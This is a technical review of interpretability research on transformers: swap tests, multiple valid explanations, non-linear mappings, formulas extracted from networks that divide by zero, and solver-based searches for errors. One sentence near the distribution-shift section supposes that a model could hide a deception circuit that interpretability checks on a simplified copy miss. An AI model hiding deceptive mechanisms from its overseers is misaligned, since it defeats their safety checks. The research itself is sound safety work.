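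The same experiment shows that matching values can be a much weaker test than swaps. Geiger and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. For the relation between the sentences' objects, the probes succeeded at nearly every location they tried, but swaps worked at only a few.

### The same answers from different algorithms

Some networks produce the same outputs on every ordinary input but run different algorithms. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang and colleagues produced two such cases by altering the Discrete Transformer.

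One example involved finding the larger of the last two numbers. With sub-MLPs available, the network typically fetched the previous number *y* and used the current number *x* to compute the larger as *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*). When Zhang and colleagues removed all the sub-MLPs and retrained the network, it used attention heads to find the larger number and copy it.

Both methods work for any two numbers, so outputs alone can't tell them apart, however many inputs someone tries. A swap can. Suppose one sequence ends in 5, 3 and another ends in 2, 9. Both networks answer 5 on the sequence ending in 5, 3. Replacing what their heads fetched with the values from the other sequence has different effects:

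| Network | Heads hold at first | Heads hold after the swap | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU identity | 5 (the previous number) | 2 | 3 |
| Attention only | 5 (the larger number) | 9 | 9 |

The other case was `spring`, in which a network predicts the position *y* of an object on a spring from a series of pushes *x*. The network typically learns the standard rule

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

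Zhang and colleagues blocked access to the last two positions, and the network learned a different rule:

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

As with `freebody`, the unusual rule follows from the standard one by substitution, here for *y*ₜ₋₁.

For an object at rest that receives a single push of 1, both rules give the positions 1, 1, 0, −1. If someone changes the recorded first position from 1 to 5 before the network predicts the fourth, the standard rule still gives −1, but the alternative gives −5. The earlier positions are part of the input, so the two rules agree only on a domain of consistent motions. Adding inconsistent motions to that domain would distinguish the rules by their outputs. Adding more numbers to the domain would not distinguish the two ways of finding a maximum.

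In both cases, the extracted code shows the change in algorithm. This is good evidence that the extraction picks up real differences between networks, but the changes were large, and Zhang and colleagues knew which routes they had blocked. Their accuracy and error figures measure outputs, so they don't test whether a program and its network respond the same way to a swap.

### How many explanations fit one network

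Swaps can rule out an explanation, but several may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability leave only one. They define an explanation as an algorithm and its location in the network, and call it identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that passes the tests.

Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network is small enough to search thoroughly, and Méloux and colleagues did so from two directions:

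- **From the network to an algorithm.** They looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is gone. They found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.
- **From an algorithm to the network.** They took two candidate formulas for XOR and searched for neurons on which every swap gave the predicted result. They found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each formula.

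Some of this freedom comes from choosing the cutoff above which a neuron's value counts as "true". For example, a neuron that adds two bits has a value of 0, 1 or 2, so it computes OR if the cutoff is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5. The gates also have to fit together across layers, which eliminates many readings. But two bits have only four combinations, so there is little evidence to choose between the rest.

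Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with other logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

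These totals count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. That makes sense for someone who wants to edit the network, but someone who only wants to know the algorithm has fewer alternatives to consider. Some still remain, as the two XOR formulas show.

The networks are also tiny. To test something larger, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This suggests that richer data doesn't remove the problem, but they couldn't search the whole network, and they counted circuits here rather than algorithms.

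Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If people only need to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. They describe an earlier dispute that depended on this question. Makelov and colleagues had objected that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still let people predict and manipulate the network.

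For readers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

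An ordinary network may spread a variable over many neurons, so a mapping from single neurons to variables can fail even when the algorithm is right. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns the mapping by gradient descent. It rotates a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated numbers, and rotates the activations back before the rest of the network runs. Training adjusts the rotation to maximize the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

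A rotation can only find variables that lie along directions in the layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then passes the swap test on every network that solves the task, under some further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
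- Each layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Each layer has some state that leads to any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the test can succeed because the mapping carries out the algorithm itself. Since the layer preserves the whole input, a complicated enough mapping can calculate any variable from the layer. After a swap, the mapping can translate the result back into whichever state makes the network give the required answer.

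Sutter and colleagues then checked whether training can find such mappings. In one task, the network has to determine whether the first two of four items match each other if and only if the last two do. For two of the three algorithms they tried, the accuracy of swaps fell in the third layer with rotations but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear mappings. The most complex mapping exceeded 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. The third algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the mapping being too small. The claim about "any algorithm" is therefore so far more a mathematical result than a practical one.

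The results were more extreme on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave the book to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear mappings made the algorithm fit untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy.

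The proof guarantees only that a mapping exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to an extreme form of overfitting. In one experiment, a mapping they trained on some names failed on others. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false matches, but it may not expose all of them, because many of the learned mappings did work on ordinary held-out data.

Limiting the mapping to rotations is another defence. On the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the test measures the model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations will miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly, and there is no agreed limit on how complex the mapping may be.

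### What named variables settle

Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer mostly avoid this choice because their architecture fixes the mapping before training. The variable `V1` in the code corresponds to the column `V1` in the residual stream, so nobody has to train a mapping that might add its own computation. The columns already hold explicit values, so there is also no need to choose a cutoff between "true" and "false", as there was with the XOR networks.

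One can test a program's responses by copying a variable's value from one run of the network into another, making the same change to the variable of that name in the code, and comparing the results. For a Transformer Program, the translation is exact, so the hard model and the code should still agree after the swap, unless the swap leads to a branch that the conversion removed as unreachable. Agreement is less certain for the Discrete Transformer, because a swap can give a sub-MLP two inputs that never occur together in normal use, and the formula was never fitted to that pair.

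The architecture doesn't fix the mapping for a program that someone has simplified. In the attention-only network for the larger of two numbers, two heads copy the same value, and the printed output is

```
output = 1.07 * V1 + -0.07 * V2
```

A reader would naturally replace this with one variable, the larger number. If that variable corresponds to `V1` alone, the simplified program can fail the swap test. Suppose the larger number is 1 in the first run and 9 in the second. Swapping only `V1` from the second run into the first gives 1.07 × 9 − 0.07 × 1 = 9.56, which rounds to 10, while the simplified program gives 9. If the variable corresponds to both heads together, the answers agree. So even here the result depends on the choice of mapping, though the choice is among a few columns rather than arbitrary functions.

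Simplification can also remove the variables that a test would need. If someone changes `V3` in the parity network, the simplified formula has no matching variable to change, because it doesn't describe that step.

Named variables also don't explain how each component works internally, since a lookup table records an MLP's outputs but not how its hidden layer produces them. The names don't explain what the values mean either. In Friedman and colleagues' program, reading category 13 as a mismatched bracket is a person's interpretation, which someone would have to check against the inputs that produce that category.

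## Where a fitted formula departs from the network it replaces

PySR fits a Discrete Transformer's formulas only to values in the validation data, so a formula isn't guaranteed to match the network on other values. A lookup table in a Transformer Program, by contrast, covers every input its MLP could receive.

Zhang and colleagues chose fitting because they want the abstract rule behind the network's operations. Looking for such a rule can mean dropping some of what the network does, and a reader who sees only the finished code can't tell whether the dropped parts were noise.

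A fitted formula's agreement with a network at a few points is weak evidence that the two agree between those points. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a circuit in a language model can compute a very different function from the full model and still give the same output on one example. Adding connections may bring the circuit closer to the model overall while moving it further away on that example.

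### A formula that divides by zero

The `add_mod_3` task asks for a running total modulo 3, i.e. the remainder after dividing the total by 3. As in the program for ordinary running totals, `V0` is the previous answer and the heads fetch the next input. Without the setup lines, the printed program is:

```
V1[9:] = V0[:-9]
V2[9:] = V0[:-9]
V3 = ((-0.70 / (((V0 + V1) + 0.59) * -0.56)) - 1.69) + (1.05 / (V0 + (V1 - 2.53)))
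output = -0.53 * V3 + 0.47 * V2 + -0.32 * V1 + 0.16 * V0
```

Both heads hold the same number, and `V3` depends only on the sum *s* of the previous answer and the next input:

$$V_3 = \frac{1.25}{s + 0.59} + \frac{1.05}{s - 2.53} - 1.69$$

The output head multiplies this by −0.53 and adds about 0.155*s*. The next table compares the program with a formula that uses ReLUs instead of division:

$$s - 3\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(s-3)$$

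A sub-MLP with two hidden units could supply the ReLU terms. The values come from working through the printed code by hand; *Weights to Code* doesn't report them.

| *s* | Correct answer | Printed program | ReLU formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2.5 | none | 19.62 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |

The printed program is right for sums *s* from 0 to 4, but it divides by zero at *s* = 2.53, and its output grows without limit near that value. The correct answer drops from 2 to 0 between *s* = 2 and *s* = 3, and this pole gives the formula a sudden jump in the right place.

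The sub-MLP can't behave this way, because it is continuous. The formula gives `V3` as −3.19 at *s* = 2 and 0.89 at *s* = 3. If the sub-MLP has roughly those values at the two points, it must pass through every value in between as *s* rises from 2 to 3. The formula skips those values, falling from −3.19 towards minus infinity and then coming down from plus infinity to 0.89. When the sub-MLP is halfway between the two values, the formula is therefore at least 2 away from it, and the final outputs differ by at least 1.

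The good fit at whole numbers is also weak evidence for the form of the rule. Once the −0.70 and −0.56 are combined, the formula for `V3` has five adjustable constants, and *s* takes only five values, from 0 to 4. A formula of this shape could have fitted many other sets of five values. The formula does capture one regularity, that the sub-MLP responds to the sum of its inputs and not to how the sum divides between them.

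A sum of *s* = 5 could occur if the next input were 3, and the program would then return 1 instead of 2. Since Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 1.00, the test inputs were almost certainly limited to 0, 1 and 2. The program is incorrect at 5, but it might still be faithful, because the network may fail there too. We can't tell without the network's weights.

None of this matters for the inputs used in the experiment. The previous answer and the next input can each be 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine possible pairs, and all nine occur in ordinary use. Even an interchange intervention on `V1` would give the sub-MLP one of the same nine pairs. The pole matters only to someone who uses the formula on other numbers, or who reads it as an account of how the network handles the drop from 2 to 0.

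### Division in place of multiplication

The program for `bitwise_and` has a similar pole. Its inputs are two bits at the same position, `V0` and `V1`, and the lines that matter are:

```
V4 = 0.02
V5 = ((((V0 - 0.49) * 3.28) / (V1 + -0.52)) - 3.06) * 0.19
output = 0.49 * V1 + 0.48 * V0 + 0.40 * V5 + 0.02 * V4
```

By the same kind of hand calculation, the output is within 0.004 of the right answer for all four pairs of bits. But the formula divides by zero when `V1` is 0.52. With `V0` at 1, the output is −5.9 when `V1` is 0.50 and 6.9 when `V1` is 0.54.

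For bits, AND is the product *xy*, but it can also be computed by division. Dividing by *y* − 0.5 gives the same result as multiplying by 4*y* − 2, because 1/(*y* − 0.5) and 4*y* − 2 are both −2 when *y* is 0 and both 2 when *y* is 1. The parity program used a product for much the same job. The two versions agree on all four input points, so the choice between them probably depends on where PySR's search happened to end up. The code therefore doesn't show that one network multiplies and the other divides.

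### What the reported error measures

For most tasks, *Weights to Code* reports the extracted program's accuracy after rounding and a root mean squared error (RMSE), which Zhang and colleagues use "to assess extraction fidelity". The numbers fit better with an error measured against the task than with one measured against the network, though the word "fidelity" suggests a comparison with the network.

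The tasks on which the method did worst provide the clearest evidence. The network's training loss is the mean squared difference between its outputs and the correct answers, so the square root of the loss is the network's own RMSE on the task.

| Task | Program accuracy | Reported RMSE | Square root of the network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `div_3` | 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| `magnetic` | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
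| `balanced_parenthesis` | 0.98 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| `bit_addition` | 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

Averaging the losses over three random starts could explain the small mismatches. If the RMSE compared the program with the network, a faithful program for `div_3` would have an RMSE close to zero, even if the network performed badly. An unfaithful program could have any RMSE, so there would be no reason to expect 0.469.

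An earlier version of the paper lists the network's mean squared error on the test set for 17 tasks, all of which the extracted programs solve with an accuracy of 1.00. For 15 of the 17, the square root of this error equals the RMSE in the later version to all three printed digits. For `bitwise_xor` the digits match but the power of ten doesn't, and only `bitwise_not` is plainly different. Exactly correct programs could explain these matches, because the distance between such a program and the network is the same as the network's distance from the task. But this doesn't explain the matches for `div_3` and `magnetic`, because their programs are wrong.

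Zhang and colleagues also report an RMSE for some networks from which they extracted no valid program. On `parity_last2`, networks without attention heads have an RMSE of 0.5, the same as always outputting 0.5. Because there is no program to compare, this RMSE can only describe the network.

However, in the same set of tests, the RMSE is exactly 0 for two networks without sub-MLPs, `sum_last2` with one head and `spring` with two. This suggests that the RMSE here compares the program with the network, since a program for such a network contains no fitted formula and should match it perfectly, whereas trained weights seldom solve a task with no error. The RMSE may not mean the same thing everywhere in the paper.

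None of this shows that the programs are unfaithful. For the tasks with whole-number answers, some agreement between program and network can even be inferred from the accuracy and RMSE. Among the tasks with an accuracy of 1.00, `minimum_prev2` has the largest RMSE, at 0.0042. If that is the network's error, the network can be off by 0.5 or more on at most one output in about 14,000, because more errors of that size would raise the RMSE. The program also rounds to the right answer, so the two give the same rounded answer almost everywhere on the test set. But this agreement covers only sampled inputs, and it holds because both are close to the correct answers.

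This argument can't be made for tasks with decimal answers, such as `exponential_moving_average` and `free_fall_height`, because they have no accuracy figure. Their RMSEs, 0.000000404 and 0.00902, are again close to the square roots of the networks' losses, 0.000000402 and 0.00924. If these RMSEs measure the networks' error and not the programs', the paper has no figure for how well these two programs work.

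The missing experiment would run the hard model and the program on the same inputs and report the average and largest difference between their unrounded outputs. Doing the same for each sub-MLP and its formula would show where any error enters. The network's failures would be especially informative, since a faithful program for `div_3` should fail on the same third of inputs and give the same wrong answers.

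When researchers measure faithfulness directly, the reliability of the score can depend on how the test fills in the rest of the network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large candidate circuits and checked whether the one with the better faithfulness score also reproduced more of the model's behaviour on held-out data. On the Greater-Than task, the scores ranked 4.4% of pairs the wrong way round when the test filled in the rest of the network by resampling, and 53.4% when it used zeros. A complete program avoids this particular problem because it can run without the network, which leaves nothing to fill in.

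### Pruning and rounded coefficients

Even when the formulas are perfect, the last stages of extraction can make a program differ from its network. Pruning removes variables with small output weights, and one pair of results may show how much error this adds. On `sum_last2` without sub-MLPs, the RMSE is exactly 0 with one head and 0.0000525 with two. Both programs have 22 lines, so the extraction probably dropped the second head. If the RMSE is measured between program and network, pruning accounts for this tiny difference.

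Rounding the coefficients can matter more, because the error grows with the inputs. Zhang and colleagues print coefficients to two decimals for readability. When the current number is 0 and the previous one is 10, the printed code for `maximum_prev2` gives 9.95, which rounds to 10. When the previous number is 100, it gives 99.47, which rounds to 99 instead of 100. The unrounded coefficients are presumably more accurate, but the printed code fails on large numbers.

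The simplified version, *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*), has no error for any input. The network apparently does have some error, since the reported RMSE for this task is 0.0021. Simplifying the coefficients therefore made the program more correct but slightly less faithful to the network. The difference is too small to matter here. But if a network had learned a coefficient of 0.98 where the task calls for 1, its rounded answers would be correct for numbers up to 24 and start to fail soon after. Rounding 0.98 to 1 would give a program that works for all numbers, and the code would no longer show the network's fault.

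Small errors can also build up when a program reads its own answers. Suppose the running total in `add_mod_3` is 2 and every later input is 0, so that every later answer should be 2. If someone feeds each unrounded answer back into the printed code, the results are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.01 | 2.03 | 2.09 | 2.24 | 2.92 | −0.24 |

The formula is steep near 2, so each step more than doubles the previous error until the sum crosses the pole. More exact coefficients would delay the crossing, and rounding each answer before feeding it back would prevent it. The printed function takes a whole sequence that already contains the earlier totals, so testing it on correct sequences wouldn't reveal the problem.

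### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Other researchers have measured what happens when a simplified copy of a network meets inputs unlike those used to make it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on ordinary transformers. (Two of them, Friedman and Chen, also developed Transformer Programs.)

Their first network had two layers with one head each and learned to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They scored it only on brackets that closed at least ten positions after they opened, so it had to find the right opening bracket from a distance. It was always right on new sentences with familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost always right on unfamiliar patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting than in its training data.

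They then simplified the head in the second layer in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training sequences.
- **Clusters.** They sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its group.
- **One-hot attention.** They put all the weight on the highest-scoring position, much as hardening does.

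With only four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns it diverged considerably from the original, which still handled them almost perfectly. Clustering had a similar effect. Anyone who studied these simplified networks would have underestimated how well the original generalised.

One-hot attention matched the original network on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. This simplification doesn't depend on any data, so a poor choice of examples can't explain the difference. At those depths, the original spread some attention over other positions, and one-hot attention removed that error, much as rounding turns 0.98 into 1.

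Friedman and colleagues repeated the first simplification on larger networks, with four layers of four heads, that predicted the next character in Java code. The simplified networks matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about the next bracket. The gap was widest for predictions that depend on one exact earlier item, such as repeating a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to be an induction head, which uses the same mechanism as the letters-and-numbers program.

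Such gaps arise partly because the variation in a network's activations isn't a reliable guide to what its output depends on. In a follow-up demonstration, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) simplified an MLP that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With two dimensions, the simplified network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it took at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

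The pattern also appears in somewhat larger language models. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders, two methods that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, the descriptions became less faithful as the new text became less similar to the text used to build them. Text from a different period reduced faithfulness least, while text from a different domain or written to mislead the model reduced it more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the general difficulty the "proxy fidelity problem" and notes that it affects safety checks, because the original model may have a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in a simplified copy.

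These experiments didn't test the Discrete Transformer, whose formulas describe small components with one or two inputs each. But PySR's formulas depend on a sample of data, as the reduced dimensions and clusters did, so they are also worth testing on inputs outside that sample. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time and expected that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger differences, and an extracted program replaces every component at once.

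## Errors and readability in exactly extracted programs

The code extracted from a Transformer Program reproduces the hard model's mistakes as well as its right answers. Lee and colleagues looked for those mistakes in their 2026 audit. They trained networks on nine tasks, seven from the original study and two kinds of addition from the reproduction by Oosterlaar and colleagues. For each task, they trained 48 configurations (one to four layers, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads and 2, 4 or 8 MLPs per layer) from five random starts each, for a total of 2,160 networks.

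### Scoring whole answers

Earlier studies mostly scored these programs by token accuracy, which gives partial credit. Lee and colleagues also report sequence accuracy, which requires every token in a sequence to be correct. The table shows the network they selected for each task, ordered from lowest to highest sequence accuracy.

| Task | Token accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
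| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Small error rates add up over a long answer. On Dyck-1, the network labels 15 positions. If each label were right 99.89% of the time, independently of the others, about 98.4% of answers would be completely right, which is close to the measured figure.

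Addition has a further problem because the token score counts the filler symbols that follow the answer. The filler is needed because the output has as many positions as the input. For 19 + 22, the scored output is the digits 4 and 1 followed by three filler symbols. A network that got only the filler right would score 60% on this sum.

These networks were also selected from a large search. For addition, the networks from three of the five random starts got no complete answer right. Results for double histograms also vary a lot between runs, and two student reproductions got very different scores. At the published network size, Oosterlaar and colleagues kept the best of five runs and reached a token accuracy of 99.67%. Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues, in *Reproduction Blog*, got only 64.11%. Their score stayed between 63% and 68% when they varied the dataset from 5,000 to 100,000 examples,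 so chance may not fully explain the difference.

### A count with no label

The selected histogram network got every answer in its test set right. But given seven copies of the digit 4, the program extracted from it returns 6 at every position instead of 7. This input is within the training range of one to seven digits, each from 0 to 5.

The code shows where the error arises. Slightly condensed, the relevant lines are:

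```
pattern = select(tokens, tokens, num_predicate_0_0)  # "4" matches "4"
count = aggregate_sum(pattern, ones)                 # 7 at every position
predictions = classes[logits.argmax(-1)]             # classes are 1 to 6
```

The head counts all seven 4s correctly, but the classifier only has labels from 1 to 6. The labels come from the training data, and no training example had an answer of 7. Only six inputs in the domain need that label, one for each digit repeated seven times. The network's own classifier also lacks a 7, so the extracted program faithfully reproduces the network's error rather than introducing a new one.

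Lee and colleagues then ran a second histogram network of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42: the six inputs in which a digit occurs seven times, and 36 of the 216 in which a digit occurs six times. Because only about one input in 8,000 fails, a random test of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time.

The missing label doesn't explain the other 36 failures, because the classifier could output a 6. In principle, one weight and one constant per label are enough to identify a count *c*. For example, if each label *k* has the score 2*kc* − *k*², the label equal to *c* always scores highest. But training has to find suitable weights for every label, and a handful of examples with a count of six probably doesn't determine them well.

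To fix both problems, Lee and colleagues retrained the whole network on data with many more high counts. They specially constructed 45% of the examples, most of which repeated a single digit. All five random starts produced a hard model that answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. Because the extraction preserves the hard model's answers, the Python programs should also be correct on these inputs.

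The retrained programs are correct, but they don't simply output the count. For seven copies of 4, one of them counts 7 at each position and then adds up the seven counts to get 49. Both numbers affect the scores at the first position:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count, 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
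| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count itself favours the wrong answer by almost 16 points, and the remaining contributions favour it by about 61. The program gets the right answer, 7, only because the sum of counts favours 7 by about 90.

### Searching for errors with a solver

Testing every input becomes impractical as the domain grows, so Lee and colleagues also looked for errors with Z3, a solver that engineers use to verify hardware and software. Z3 takes a list of logical constraints with unknown values. If it finishes, it either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist.

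For histograms of seven digits, the unknowns are the digits. Some constraints limit each digit to between 0 and 5. Others reproduce the network's calculations, from the matches that each head finds to the label with the highest score. A final constraint requires at least one output to differ from the true count. Any solution is an input that the network gets wrong, and if there is no solution, the network is correct at that length.

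The constraints are a separate description of the network and could contain mistakes. Lee and colleagues therefore run each solution through the extracted Python program and accept it as a counterexample only if the program's answer is also wrong. Otherwise they exclude that input and search again, up to twenty times. This catches false alarms, but if faulty constraints make Z3 wrongly report that there are no errors, there is no input to rerun.

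The definition of a right answer can also be too loose. For frequency ranking, the constraints require every digit to appear and the counts never to increase, but they don't restrict the order of tied digits, so a program could break ties wrongly and still pass.

The search is also slow. For the final double-histogram program, Z3 took about 100 minutes to rule out errors at length seven (counting the start marker) and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of length eight and found no errors. Running all the inputs of length seven would also have been practical, since there are only 46,656.

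A solver is more useful when there are too many inputs to run the program on all of them. Dyck-2 has over a billion possible sequences of 15 brackets, and the audit still found one that the selected program gets wrong. Finding one error can be much easier than proving there are none.

Neither method covers inputs longer than those it checks. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) address inputs of any length for programs in C-RASP, a counting-based version of RASP. Their Dyck-1 program uses the same four rules for any sequence, counting opening and closing brackets and recording a violation if the closing ones ever outnumber the opening ones. They translate such programs into Lustre, a language for processing endless streams of data. Existing verification tools can then analyse the programs and check whether two of them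 accept exactly the same inputs.

No method can answer every such question, because it is undecidable in general whether a C-RASP program accepts a trivial set of inputs. Jiang and colleagues take their programs from existing benchmarks or search for them using examples, rather than extracting them from trained networks. The rules in a learned Transformer Program often refer to particular positions, so a successful check at one length is little evidence about longer inputs.

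A solver can also test faithfulness by searching for an input on which a program and a network disagree. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this for small circuits. At the scale of GPT-2, it verifies a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks on 1,280 prompts. This required changing the network first, including replacing some of its attention heads with programs.

### Gains and remaining errors

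Lee and colleagues also changed the training data for other tasks. The table shows sequence accuracy for the originally selected networks and for the best networks after all their experiments, with an example of an error the best networks still make. In the addition task with hints, a letter before each digit marks its place in the number.

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
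| Double histogram | 97.45 | 100.00 | None found with up to seven digits |
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.79 | 3 1 3 becomes 3 3 3 |
| Dyck-2 | 95.75 | 96.50 | Some sequences of 15 brackets |
| Frequency ranking | 16.45 | 57.60 | 1 3 4 3 4 4 4 gives 4 1 1 |
| Addition | 2.73 | 76.30 | 19 + 22 gives 31 |
| Addition with hints | 39.66 | 84.22 | 9 + 99 gives 107 |

The addition networks improved the most. Much of the gain came from choosing the lengths of the numbers so that 55% of the examples added two two-digit numbers. This raised sequence accuracy to 58.48% without hints and 65.20% with them, although Lee and colleagues also requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000. The rest of the gain came from larger networks and different training times.

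The new addition scores don't show that the networks can add unfamiliar numbers, because most of the test questions had probably appeared in training. There are at most 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers, and the training data contained repeats and could overlap with the test data. Even so, the network without hints got almost a quarter of the test questions wrong.

For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues added examples in which at least three digits tie for the highest count. They also used more data and larger variables, and the new test set contained more ties, so the difference between the two scores can't be attributed to the added ties alone. In a separate comparison, requesting 50,000 random examples instead of 20,000 reduced average token accuracy from 81.78% to 69.16%, and all five runs scored below all of the original five.

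The method that repaired the histogram programs made sorting worse. The original sorting program scored 100% on its test set but turns six 3s into a 1 and five 3s. Lee and colleagues tried six training mixtures and checked each resulting hard model on all 19,530 inputs of up to six digits. Four of the results are:

| Training data | Wrong answers in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
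| 45% high counts | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| Varied base with 30% difficult cases | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
| Varied base with 50% difficult cases | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

Repeating examples many times fixed the errors on inputs made of six identical digits, but led to more mistakes on other inputs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the repeated examples left less room for different ones. Keeping a varied base of examples produced one network that is correct on the whole domain, out of about 30 retraining attempts, so the method doesn't reliably produce such a network.

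The audit's results also apply to different stages of the conversion:

| Result | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 57.60% on frequency ranking | Soft model |
| No errors on 335,922 histogram inputs or 19,530 sorting inputs | Hard model |
| No errors on 279,936 double-histogram inputs | Python program |
| Wrong answers to 19 + 22 and 9 + 99 | Python program |

Since hardening can lower accuracy, the Python program for frequency ranking may score well below 57.60%.

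### A correct count and a wrong ranking

For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, ranking the digits from most to least common gives 4 3 1. The program extracted before the training changes returns 4 4 1, and the one extracted afterwards returns 4 1 1. Both are wrong at the second position.

In the earlier program, one head counts the 4s in the input, correctly finding four, and passes the result to the first two output positions. In the later program, the head with the same name counts occurrences of the digit at the current position. At the second position, that digit is 3, and the head correctly counts two 3s. The table shows what each count adds to the scores at the second position.

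| Contribution | Earlier: answer 3 | Earlier: answer 4 | Later: answer 3 | Later: answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| The head's count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In both programs, the other contributions favour 3 over the program's final answer, but the count reverses the order. Lee and colleagues conclude that the mistake is in how the classifier uses the count, not in the counting.

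The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that this count caused the error. In the earlier program, the count shifts the comparison between 3 and 4 by about 7.1 points, and 4 wins by about 7.0. Any other contribution that large would look just as decisive if someone subtracted it instead. Removing the count might not produce a 3, because answer 1 also outscored 3, with 10.887. Lee and colleagues point out that subtracting the count's direct contribution is not the same as removing the head, because the count may also influence later components.

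The later program chose answer 1 by only 0.005 over answer 4, which scored 13.766, so a tiny change in the weights would have brought back the earlier program's mistake. The two networks started from different random weights, so comparing them doesn't show what the extra ties in training changed.

### Readable parts and an unknown algorithm

Each frequency program has 96 components, with 16 heads and 8 MLPs in each of its four layers. The earlier program is 2,145 lines long and the later one 2,022, not counting the classifier's weights. Lee and colleagues could explain parts of particular answers, but they did not work out how either program ranks digits in general.

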